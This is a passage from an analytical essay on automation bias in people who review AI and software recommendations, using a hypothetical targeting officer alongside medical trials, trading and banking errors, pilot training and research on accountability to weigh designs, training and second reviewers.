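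In a second experiment, participants searched the internet to check the model's long answers. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, and the model's guidance on how to check them did not help overall. They may have looked mainly for pages that agreed with what they had just read. A "see more evidence" button could similarly make an officer more confident in the software's label, even when it is wrong, if most of the evidence it shows supports that label.

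### Confidence levels and reminders of error

A confidence level can tell the reviewer how strong her own evidence has to be. Let *p* be the software's stated confidence, and let *L* be how many times more likely she would be to see her own evidence if the recommendation were right than if it were wrong. If the software has not already used that evidence, she should approve when

*L* > (*Cw* / *Cm*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

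If a wrong strike is twenty times as bad as a lost target, a nomination marked "90 per cent" needs evidence with an *L* above 2.2 to justify a strike, and one marked "60 per cent" needs an *L* above 13.3. The observers' report of soldiers in the earlier example had an *L* of 4.5, which is enough for the first nomination but not the second.

This works only if the numbers are accurate, so that about nine in ten of the nominations marked "90 per cent" are right, and if people use them. In the meal experiment, one of the ordinary designs added the AI's confidence level whenever the AI was unsure. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between this design and an explanation alone.

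The strongest result for warnings about accuracy comes from a trial with physicians in Pakistan, reported in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 72 physicians six written cases, each with an optional recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors that the researchers had planted.

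One group of physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a score and a green, amber or red light for each case. The score averaged ratings from three AI models of different families. Experts who did not know which group a physician was in marked the diagnostic reasoning, and the second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

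That is good evidence that the warnings, taken together, helped these physicians with these cases. All of the physicians had already received AI training, at least ten hours according to the trial's registry entry, so the warnings provided a benefit that the training had not. It is less clear which part of the warnings helped. The light for each case is a likelier cause than the general accuracy figure, because Skitka's student participants knew that their aid was fallible and still relied on it too much.

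The light added the opinions of three other models as well as changing the display. The researchers had planted the errors, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, a misleading symptom may lead all four models to the same wrong diagnosis, and the physician will see a green light beside it. Such a light would therefore probably work less well in a hospital than it did in the trial. The single reasoning score also doesn't show how much of the gain came from physicians rejecting wrong advice, or whether they also began to doubt correct advice.

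### Showing the evidence, its age and its source

Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that even cognitive forcing, as designers now use it, explains only the machine's choice and doesn't help people assess the other options. Miller proposes tools that help people weigh evidence for and against several hypotheses. Under such a design, the officer would start with "command post", "farm" and "empty" side by side instead of "command post, 90 per cent". The intercepted calls, the vehicle tracks and the washing on the line would each appear under whichever hypothesis they support.

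The officer also needs to know how old each item is. If 3 per cent of buildings change their use each year, about 26 per cent will have changed after ten years. A record that was 90 per cent reliable when an analyst made it would then be only about 66 per cent reliable, and a screen that still showed "90 per cent" would be misleading. If the screen also showed the record's date, the officer could see that he needed a new image.

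Knowing the source of each item of evidence helps a reviewer avoid counting the same information twice, for example when two entries come from one informant or when the software has already used a report from the reviewer's own observers.

Checking recommendations takes reading time, and people use that time badly without guidance. In workshops that Faas and colleagues ran, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and look for errors there. An officer might similarly want to see the oldest or most doubtful item first, instead of twenty items in order of arrival.

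This design has less direct support than the others. The case for it rests on arithmetic and on disasters such as the school strike in Minab. But commanders there reportedly bypassed alerts about old intelligence, so displaying a date does not guarantee that anyone will act on it.

### The 711 warnings at Citigroup

A trading error at Citigroup is an unusually well-documented case of someone dismissing a warning. On 2 May 2022, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million worth of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value, creating an order worth $444 billion. No AI had recommended the sale, and the trader was checking their own work, but like other reviewers, they had to approve an action on a screen before it became hard to undo.

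The *Final Notice* (2024) from each of two British regulators, the FCA and the PRA, describes each step. The trader first looked at a field that normally showed the order's value. The data feed behind it had failed, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader had expected 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

A box then appeared with 711 warnings in a single scrolling list that showed 18 at a time. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were soft warnings. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down, which dismissed all the soft warnings at once. The warning about the order's total size was at the bottom of the list, and it showed only that the total could not be found because market data was missing.

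The length of the list does not fully explain why the trader missed the error, because the trader also clicked "OK" on a second, short box. This box appeared after the hard blocks had removed part of the order. It showed the number of remaining share orders, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell.

The trader accepted the second box even though it was short, readable and showed the correct figure. The regulators do not explain why. The trader had already seen the expected number once and may have considered the size settled, or may have clicked out of habit, as doctors do with drug alerts.

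The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the order's total value would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, and by 2022 it cancelled any order above $4 billion. The London desk did not get one until 11 days after the error.

Hard limits leave no room for judgment, so they suit cases where almost no legitimate action lies beyond the limit. They still need maintenance. Citigroup had another control that suspended trading in a share when its price moved too far. Staff raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in the turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the error. A targeting system that blocks strikes on hospitals also needs maintenance, because it will not block a strike on a hospital missing from its database.

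### Defaults, delays and staged actions

Designers also decide what happens if the reviewer does nothing. In a 2003 experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, 42 per cent of volunteers agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in, and 82 per cent remained donors when they had to opt out. A screen with "approve" already selected will probably produce more approvals than one with "refuse" selected. The default is likely to move the detection rate and the false veto rate in the same direction, because it does not help the reviewer tell a farmhouse from a command post. It therefore makes sense to choose the default according to whether a wrong approval or a wrong refusal would be worse.

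Delays can help more, because new evidence may arrive. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. They can use the time to contact the customer.

A staged action carries out a decision in parts, with a chance to stop between them. A surgeon can drain an infected foot tonight and decide in the morning whether to amputate the leg. At Citigroup, the remaining orders went to a program that divided each sale into small pieces and spread them over the day. By the time the trader cancelled, about 14 minutes after the first warnings, other controls had suspended most of the orders and only $1.4 billion of shares had been sold. The bank lost $48 million, much less than an immediate sale of $189 billion might have cost.

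The staging worked only because the trader looked again. The trader opened a different program to check a colleague's entry, expecting to see that the desk held about $1 billion more in shares than before, but saw a large and growing negative number. The teams monitoring trades did not alert the trader. One of them emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

A commander can also approve a strike in stages, first approving it provisionally and sending the aircraft, then keeping the power to cancel until the pilot releases the bomb. If observers near the building would notice half of all wrong targets before then, the expected harm from a wrong provisional approval falls from 20 units to 10, and the commander needs to be only 91 per cent sure at the first stage instead of 95.

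An officer who knows that observers will review the strike after him has a reason to check less, and the observers may assume that he has already checked. The second review is a safeguard only if the observers are present and can cancel the strike without having to prove that the officer was wrong.

### One targeting screen

A single screen for the farmhouse can combine these designs. The officer first sees recent images with no label and records whether he sees a command post, a farm or something he can't identify. The label then appears beside the evidence for and against it, with dates and sources. If a separate system's output conflicts with the label, a red light appears. No option is preselected, and the officer cannot approve if the newest image is more than a week old.

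The table gives the support for each element and what would remain of it if the officer had about a minute to decide, as the Patriot crew did in 2003.

| Element | Support | With a minute to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a judgment before seeing the label | Experiments with civilians, mixed results | Too slow |
| Reasons that the officer can check at a glance | Maze experiments | Possible, if one mark on the picture is enough |
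| Evidence for and against | One experiment, helpful only when the AI was wrong | Too slow to read in full |
| A light based on other systems' estimates | One trial with physicians, as part of a package | Possible, if software calculates it |
| Dates and sources | Inferred from Minab and from the missing data at Citigroup | Only the most important date |
| A hard limit on the age of the images | Inferred from trading limits | Instant, but there may be no time to get a new image |
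| Nothing selected in advance | Inferred from the organ donation experiment | Possible, but doing nothing may be fatal |
| A chance to cancel after approval | Inferred from Citigroup's staged sale | Only if the weapon allows it |

None of the evidence for these designs comes from soldiers reviewing strikes, and the benefits may not add up when the designs are combined. An officer who has to record a judgment, read two columns of evidence and interpret an indicator light may do each less carefully. The army could test this by adding one element at a time and counting how often officers approve wrong recommendations and how often they reject correct ones.

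Most of these elements are practical in the farmhouse case, because the building won't move and a few more minutes of checking matter little compared with killing a family. The hard limit on image age is the least burdensome, since it takes none of the officer's time unless the images are old. It would still need an exception for cases such as a commander who is about to leave, and the exception could easily become another button that officers click without thinking. Citigroup's hard blocks worked where its soft warnings failed because the trader couldn't click past them. An army that needs exceptions could require someone outside the officer's section to approve them.

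When operators have only a minute to decide, designers have to do most of the thinking beforehand. They can choose the one or two facts most likely to contradict a target's label and display them prominently. On the Vincennes, one such fact was that the aircraft was climbing. The Patriot crew's screen could have shown how many seconds remained before they had to fire, since the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited. But a countdown might make a frightened crew fire sooner, so the army would have to test it in a simulator first.

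## Training, practice and the loss of skill

A simulator that can test a countdown can also train the crew that will use it. This training can take several forms. A targeting officer might hear in a lecture that people rely too much on software. She might learn how her own software fails, for example that it often mistakes parked tractors for army lorries. Or she might practise with software that sometimes wrongly nominates a farmhouse as a target, and find out afterwards that she approved it. The evidence is strongest for this kind of practice, although most of it comes from students managing a simulated spacecraft.

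### Warnings and rehearsed failures

In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested whether people check software more carefully after seeing it fail. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault, and participants could open gauges and graphs to check the diagnosis. During training, some saw the aid make wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could make mistakes.

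Participants who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during practice checked later ones more thoroughly, though not always completely. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, five people, about a fifth of all participants, followed it. That is too few to show whether the practice had prevented any errors.

The benefit was also narrow. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) report in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that practice with wrong diagnoses had not made people check more often when the aid reported no fault. They then tested training with missed faults on 23 students. For about half, the aid failed to report two of the ten faults during training. The rest trained with an aid that worked perfectly and received only a warning.

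In the test, 18 per cent of the students who had practised with unannounced faults missed the first fault, compared with 80 per cent of those who had only received the warning. But 74 per cent of all the students followed a wrong diagnosis at the end, and the groups barely differed. Practice had taught students to distrust the alarm but not the diagnosis. Similarly, an officer who has practised refusing wrong nominations may still not look for a clinic that the software has left off its map.

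By the second unannounced fault, the students who had only received a warning did about as well as those who had been trained, so one failure had taught them what the training would have. An officer could learn the same way from a real failure, but only after a strike had hit a clinic and someone had told him about it.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger version with 88 engineering students. All of them spent about four hours learning the system and diagnosing faults by hand, passed a test and were told to always check the aid. The aid then gave half of them a wrong diagnosis early in the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it (4.5 per cent), compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before (20 per cent).

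In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure kept checking more of the relevant readings than those who had not (97 per cent against 92), even as their trust in the aid recovered. The researchers detected no increase in the time they took. But the error counts are weaker evidence that the protection lasts. When only five correct diagnoses came before the final wrong one, the early failure cut the number of students who followed the wrong diagnosis from 6 of 22 to none. When 20 correct diagnoses came before it, the number fell only from 3 of 22 to 2 of 22. Even the longer sessions lasted only about two hours, and an officer may work for months before hearing of another failure.

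More checking would not have prevented all the errors. Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it, but four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote, concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. In his experiments, practice made errors rarer but did not eliminate them, which is consistent with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate".

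The evidence for teaching people where a system is weak is less direct. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2019 that people worked better with an AI whose errors followed a simple pattern, because they could learn when to overrule it. In related work, they showed that an update that makes an AI more accurate can still make the team perform worse, if the new version fails on cases where people had learned to trust it. An officer who knows about the tractors would therefore need retraining after each update.

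### Physicians trained to use AI

Twenty hours of AI training did not protect physicians in Pakistan from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint since published in a journal, reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025, before they tested the traffic-light warnings. The 44 physicians had taken a course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.

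Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. The table gives the preprint's results.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

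According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the reasoning score gave physicians points for naming plausible diagnoses, identifying the findings for and against each one, and proposing sensible next steps. A physician could therefore lose points without choosing the wrong diagnosis.

The averages understate the harm from the wrong advice, because they include three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. Some physicians never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT.

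All the physicians in the trial were trained. The results show that 20 hours of training was not enough, but not whether it helped, since untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians who received some wrong advice would have done better with no AI advice.

A related trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025), did include a group without AI. Fifty-eight physicians with AI training completed it. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4 per cent, compared with 42.6 per cent for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so these physicians probably also rejected or overlooked good advice.

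Everyone in the Pakistani trial received the training, so the trial measured the value of the model and not of the course. In the American trial that Sánchez described, access to GPT-4 raised the median score by only two points. The larger gain in Pakistan may not be due to the training, because the American physicians scored 74 per cent without AI and had much less room to improve.

### Students and cadets

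Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, combined a lecture on AI's abilities and limits with practice on a case. They had 185 second-year medical students rank the possible diagnoses, consult a chatbot and rank them again. The second ranking was more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. The students who were least accurate at first improved the most.

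Both the students who improved and those who got worse reported more influence from the AI than the remaining 94 did. They could tell that it had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better. Since every student heard the lecture, the exercise cannot show what the lecture contributed. Hayden and colleagues recommend a teacher-led discussion after such cases, where the 26 students who got worse would at least learn that they had given up a better answer.

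Students can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 111 medical students answered 25 exam questions. Correct AI explanations did not improve their scores, and plausible wrong ones lowered them. Students who read the wrong explanations tended to be confident whether or not their answers were right.

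Ong and colleagues contrast this with a year-long study of 372 senior students who used AI on hospital wards under experienced doctors. Students who engaged more with AI later reported understanding it better, and then thinking more critically. Supervision may explain the difference, but the students rated themselves, and the trial showed how unreliable a student's confidence can be.

The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as young civilians, which seems to be better evidence for training. But Kahn and colleagues had no untrained cadets for comparison, because the academy teaches every cadet about AI. It also made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for the 2024–25 academic year. West Point selects its students, and the students choose a military career. If it attracts people who were already careful with advice, the gap would appear even if the lessons had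 taught them nothing.

The academy could test whether a course on AI works by drawing lots to decide when each cadet takes it. Half of the cadets in a year would take the course in the autumn and the other half in the spring, and everyone would take the aircraft test in between. The two halves would differ only by chance in talent, age and enthusiasm for AI, so a large gap in errors would be good evidence that the course works.

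### Losing the ability to judge alone

Training may persuade an officer to open the images, but he also has to recognise a farmhouse when he sees one. Let *a* be the share of wrong recommendations that he checks and *s*, as before, the chance that a check exposes the error. If he approves whatever he doesn't check, his detection rate is

*d* = *a* × *s*.

Suppose a reviewer checks 60 per cent of an AI system's wrong target nominations and recognises the error in 80 per cent of those, so he detects 48 per cent of the errors. Practice with the system's failures leads him to check 90 per cent, which raises his detection rate to 72 per cent. He then spends two years approving nominations and never finds a target himself. If he still checks 90 per cent of the wrong nominations but recognises the error in only 50 per cent of those, his detection rate drops to 45 per cent, lower than before the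 training.

Losing skill also makes checking less worthwhile. In the earlier example, 10 per cent of nominations are wrong, a wrong strike counts as a loss of 20 units and a check as a loss of half a unit, so a check is worth making only if *s* is above 25 per cent. If the reviewer's *s* falls below that, the army would need to retrain him or refuse the nominations, since telling him to be more careful would achieve nothing.

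In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that an operator usually has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. The operator therefore needs more skill than average, but has had less practice because of the automation. Bainbridge also noted that the first operators of automated plants had learned by running them manually, and that their successors would not have. Ong and colleagues mention the same worry in medicine, where "never skilling" means that young doctors fail to acquire an ability that senior doctors already have, but may lose.

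Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill among 19 experienced doctors at four colonoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI software to mark possible polyps. The doctors still examined some patients without the software, and the researchers compared only examinations done without it. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

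The doctors may have got used to waiting for the software to mark a polyp. But the study did not randomly assign them to work with or without AI, so other changes could explain the fall. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the earlier one. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower share than they had found without it in the earlier period. Since such software usually raises the figure, the patients or the working conditions had probably changed too.

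Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations, so the doctors may have been paying less attention rather than forgetting what an adenoma looks like. A hospital would need to know which, because a doctor can recover her attention in a day if she knows the software is off, while a lost skill takes practice to rebuild.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids in an experiment with 56 engineering students. One only diagnosed faults, another also listed the repairs, and the third carried them out once the student confirmed. Students had trouble returning to manual work after using the third aid, which had left them with a job close to a reviewer's. They relied too much on all three aids. The students had only just learned the task, so they may have lost their skill more easily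 than an experienced officer would.

*Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (2024) argues that good results with an AI assistant can keep people from noticing that their own skills are declining. A reviewer's hospital or headquarters may not notice the decline either if it only measures his performance with the assistant switched on.

### What airline pilots have to practise

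Aviation has dealt with this problem for longer than medicine or targeting. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled a flyable aircraft and never recovered, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying the aircraft manually at high altitude.

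Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation to test which skills fade. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, though they seldom practised. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew seemed to keep these abilities better.

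A reviewer's work is almost entirely this kind of thinking. If the result also applies to reviewers, an officer who clicks "approve" may become slower to notice that a satellite image contradicts a record, though the officer will still remember how to use the screen.

American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Since 2019, their simulator training has also had to include recovering from a full stall and flying manually with unreliable airspeed readings, because the crew of flight 447 faced both a stall and unreliable readings. The Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions allow, but does not require it. A rule like the 90-day one could require each targeting officer to assess a set number of buildings every month from raw images and intercepts.

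### Moral judgment as a skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that people can lose moral skill as well as technical skill. In her account, people learn to judge well by making choices and living with the results, so they get less practice when machines choose for them. She applied the argument to several technologies, including automated weapons, which she warned could deprive soldiers of experience that military ethics depends on. She also thought that well-designed technology might help people develop moral skill.

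In the command-post case, the officer has to decide whether catching the occupants tonight justifies using a bomb that endangers the neighbours. Software that estimates the harm and ranks the options can inform that decision. But if it always recommends an option, a young officer may approve hundreds of strikes without once weighing the value of a strike against the danger to people nearby for himself. He would then have little experience of making that judgement when the ranking was wrong, for instance because the software had no information about ceasefire talks.

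No study appears to have measured people's moral judgment before and after they started working with decision-support software. Such a study would be hard to do because no test can establish whether a strike was proportionate. Researchers could still test parts of the skill, such as whether officers notice a nearby clinic or give the same answer to two cases that differ only in the residents' nationality.

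Officers may also have less skill to lose than Vallor's argument implies. If they never found out what their strikes did to people living near the target, years of deciding without software may have made them more confident but not wiser. An officer who spends the time that software saves discussing difficult cases with a lawyer might judge better than his predecessors did.

### A programme for reviewers

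A training programme based on this evidence would keep the lecture short and spend most of its time on cases. The officer would assess past targets from the original images and intercepts, without the software. The army would choose cases where the truth later became known, such as the school in Minab. The surgeon's hospital could use old scans and wound photographs from patients whose feet later healed.

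This practice doesn't have to put anyone at risk. If a doctor had to perform real colonoscopies without AI, some patients might miss an early diagnosis, but she can practise safely on recorded examinations. The practice also takes little time. If each of the ten officers in the invented headquarters spent an hour a week on it, they would lose 2.4 per cent of their time for checking nominations.

In other sessions, the software would be on and would sometimes fail. These sessions would need to include both wrong nominations and missing warnings, because Bahner and colleagues found that practice with one kind of failure did not protect against the other. The sessions would also need to be repeated, because a two-hour laboratory session cannot show how long the effect lasts, and each major software update may change what the officer should look for.

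After every case, the officer would learn the right answer and which piece of evidence should have decided it. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of searching with many targets and full feedback helped volunteers find more targets afterwards, when targets were rare. Part of the improvement probably came from a greater readiness to report a target. Similarly, an officer who has just practised on a list full of farmhouses wrongly nominated as command posts may become too ready to refuse real ones, so instructors should count both the correct nominations he refuses and the wrong ones he approves.

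Officers who score well in a classroom may not do as well on a night shift, which is a reason to put seeded errors into their daily work too. The army could also train a randomly chosen half of its officers first and compare both halves three months later on cases that neither had seen.

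## Second reviewers, accountability and tests of the review itself

Even a well-trained officer will miss some wrong nominations. An army can have a second officer check the first one's work, hold both accountable for their decisions, or test how many errors they catch. Banks, hospitals and airports have tried all three methods, with mixed results.

### Whether two reviewers catch more than one

In the invented headquarters, the first officer had a detection rate of 30 per cent and let 70 per cent of the wrong nominations through. Suppose a colleague with the same detection rate reviews every nomination too, and a strike needs approval from both. If their mistakes are independent, the colleague misses 70 per cent of the errors that the officer missed, so 49 per cent get through. If both lean on the same screen, they may miss the same errors, and up to 70 per cent get through. In general,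 if each reviewer misses a share *m* of the errors and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

With a correlation of 0.5, about 60 per cent of the errors get through, so the second officer catches half as many as an independent one would.

A second veto also blocks more correct nominations. In the table, each officer is assumed to refuse 5 per cent of correct nominations. As before, a wrong strike counts as 20 units of harm and a lost target as one.

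| Reviewers | Wrong strikes approved, out of 100 | Right targets lost, out of 900 | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 70 | 45 | 1,445 |
| Two who make independent mistakes | 49 | 88 | 1,068 |
| Two who always make the same decision | 70 | 45 | 1,445 |
| Two who each check less and detect only 15% | 72 | 88 | 1,533 |

If each officer counts on the other to be careful, a pair can let more errors through than one careful officer, as the last row shows. This happens when each partner's detection rate falls below 1 − √(1 − *d*), which is about 16 per cent here. Even the independent pair does more harm than refusing the whole list (900 units), because neither officer has enough evidence to judge the nominations.

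Skitka's second experiment, published in a journal as *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone and found that an extra crew member made no difference. Participants overall missed an average of 31 per cent of the unannounced events and followed 54 per cent of the wrong instructions. If partners had made independent mistakes and corrected each other, the figures for pairs would have been about 10 and 29 per cent.

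Both students were watching the same aid on the same screen. They may also have made less effort because they shared the job, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as individuals when spotting brief flashes on a screen. But the co-pilots in her own experiment also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, and only the pilot could press the buttons. Her result therefore applies better to a busy assistant than to a second reviewer with no other task.

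Paul Taylor and Henry Potts (2008) combined breast screening studies that compared one reader with two. When a further opinion settled disagreements, double reading found about 8 per cent more cancers and called back about 6 per cent fewer women for more tests. Each radiologist can study the mammogram directly, and in many screening programmes does so without knowing the other's decision.

If two readers each found 80 per cent of cancers and their misses were independent, together they could find 96 per cent, a fifth more than one reader. The actual gain is smaller because some cancers are hard for anyone to see, and because the person who settles a disagreement sometimes sides with the wrong reader.

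A headquarters could copy this arrangement by giving the second officer the original images and intercepts, without the software's label or the first officer's decision. A third officer would settle disagreements. If the first officer prepares the second's file instead, she sees only the evidence he chose to include.

### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them almost $900 million, most of it the bank's own money. Three people had approved the payment, and Judge Jesse Furman's February 2021 decision in the resulting lawsuit describes how they came to approve it.

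Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, could not easily pay only the interest. Staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and divert the principal to an internal Citibank account. This meant entering that account in three fields, called "front", "fund" and "principal". They entered it only in "principal", so the principal went to the lenders.

Under the bank's "six-eye" procedure, a contractor in India entered the payment, a second contractor checked it and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave final approval. All three believed that filling in the "principal" field was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but the warning gave no amount, and the interest was supposed to leave anyway.

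The second contractor discovered the error the next day. Some lenders returned their money, but others kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they could. An appeals court reversed his decision in September 2022, but for two years the bank had been unable to undo a payment that looked easy to correct.

No AI recommended this payment, but the case is useful because three reviewers with different jobs in different places made the same mistake. A fourth person with the same belief about the "principal" field would probably have approved the payment too. Someone who knew nothing about Flexcube could have caught the error by comparing the total leaving the bank with Revlon's interest bill, which was more than a hundred times smaller. Similarly, a second targeting officer is more useful checking a new satellite image than confirming that the first officer filled in the form correctly.

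### What reviewers have to answer for

Organisations often respond to a failed review by holding someone accountable for the next one. In another experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Students used a simulated cockpit with a fallible automated aid. The researchers told some students that they would have to account for their overall performance, and others for the accuracy of their decisions, their response times or their tracking of a moving target. Another group did not have to account for anything.

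Students who were held accountable for their overall performance or accuracy missed fewer unannounced events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for speed or tracking did not have the same benefit. A commander who asks his officers every evening how many nominations they have processed is therefore holding them accountable for speed, when he should be holding them accountable for accuracy or overall performance.

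The result was different with professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues detected no significant effect when they made pilots accountable, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes the same link among students and commercial pilots. Careful people may feel more accountable, so the link does not show that an employer can create the feeling. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, considers it unclear whether the older findings on accountability apply to today's automated systems.

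Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that people think more carefully when they know beforehand that they must explain their reasoning to someone whose opinion they don't know. If they know what that person wants, they tend to go along with it. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, similarly warn that anticipating a third party's preferences can make decisions worse. The same risk applies to an officer whose commander has been demanding more targets all week, because the officer knows which answer the commander wants.

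Blame for approving a wrong strike makes an officer more cautious, while blame for refusing a right one makes him less so. The balance depends partly on which mistakes come to light. Let *x* be the chance that anyone discovers a wrong approval and *y* the chance that anyone discovers a wrong refusal. If the blame for a discovered mistake is proportional to its harm, an officer who wants to avoid blame will approve when the probability that the nomination is right exceeds

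*x* × *Cw* / (*x* × *Cw* + *y* × *Cm*).

Suppose investigators discover only one wrong strike in 20, while the commander hears about every target that got away. With *Cw* at 20 and *Cm* at 1, the officer needs to be only 50 per cent sure to approve a strike, instead of 95 per cent. The software is right 90 per cent of the time, so he approves the whole list. After a scandal, investigators may discover every wrong strike, while nobody asks about refusals and only one wrong refusal in 20 comes to light. The officer then needs to be 99.8 per cent sure, so he refuses even the nominations that his observers confirmed, which are right 97.6 per cent of the time.

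Blame of either kind changes only how readily the officer refuses. To improve his checking, his superiors would have to ask what evidence he examined and why it convinced him, even when the strike turned out well.

Those questions are fair only if he had the authority and time to refuse. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that scarce time and productivity targets encourage people to routinely accept a system's output. Small procedural details can have a similar effect. An officer with 50 nominations left will be reluctant to refuse one if approving it takes one click and refusing it requires a page of explanation.

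Formal authority may not be enough either. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, such as when the aircraft is too fast or too high, and many promise not to punish them for it. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that crews abandoned only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. Most of the crews who continued landed safely, which probably taught them that they could do so again. A headquarters that wants officers to refuse doubtful targets would have to show them that colleagues who do so still get promoted.

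### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to correct algorithms in ways that research has found people mostly cannot. The rules give officials and the public a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed system because a person will check it, then blame that person when the system fails.

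Green would keep the human reviewer but require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works before relying on it. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the system. For targeting software, an army would have to publish how many wrong nominations its officers catch, or at least show the figure to a parliamentary committee. The Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop would not meet this standard, because it includes no detection rate.

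One reply is that Green is too pessimistic about people, since child-protection screeners in Allegheny County relied less on the scores that were miscalculated. But the screeners had other information about each family, so their success doesn't show that an officer with only a map reference would do as well. The case supports Green's demand to test each arrangement separately.

Mitchell and colleagues, who cite Green, agree that an overseer's presence does not make oversight reliable. They propose that organisations help overseers by rotating them before their attention fades, training them to notice their own fatigue, and maintaining their skills in the work they oversee. These measures are compatible with Green's proposal, but an organisation could adopt all of them and still not know whether its reviewers catch errors.

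A third reply is that a reviewer has value even if she misses most errors. A patient can ask his surgeon to reconsider, and an officer can refuse a plainly unlawful order. If an oversight rule were repealed, an agency might also keep using the same flawed software with no reviewer. Whether the rule does harm therefore depends on what the agency would do without it. Green's objection is strongest where lawmakers would have banned or delayed the software if nobody had promised them a human check.

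### Testing with false threats

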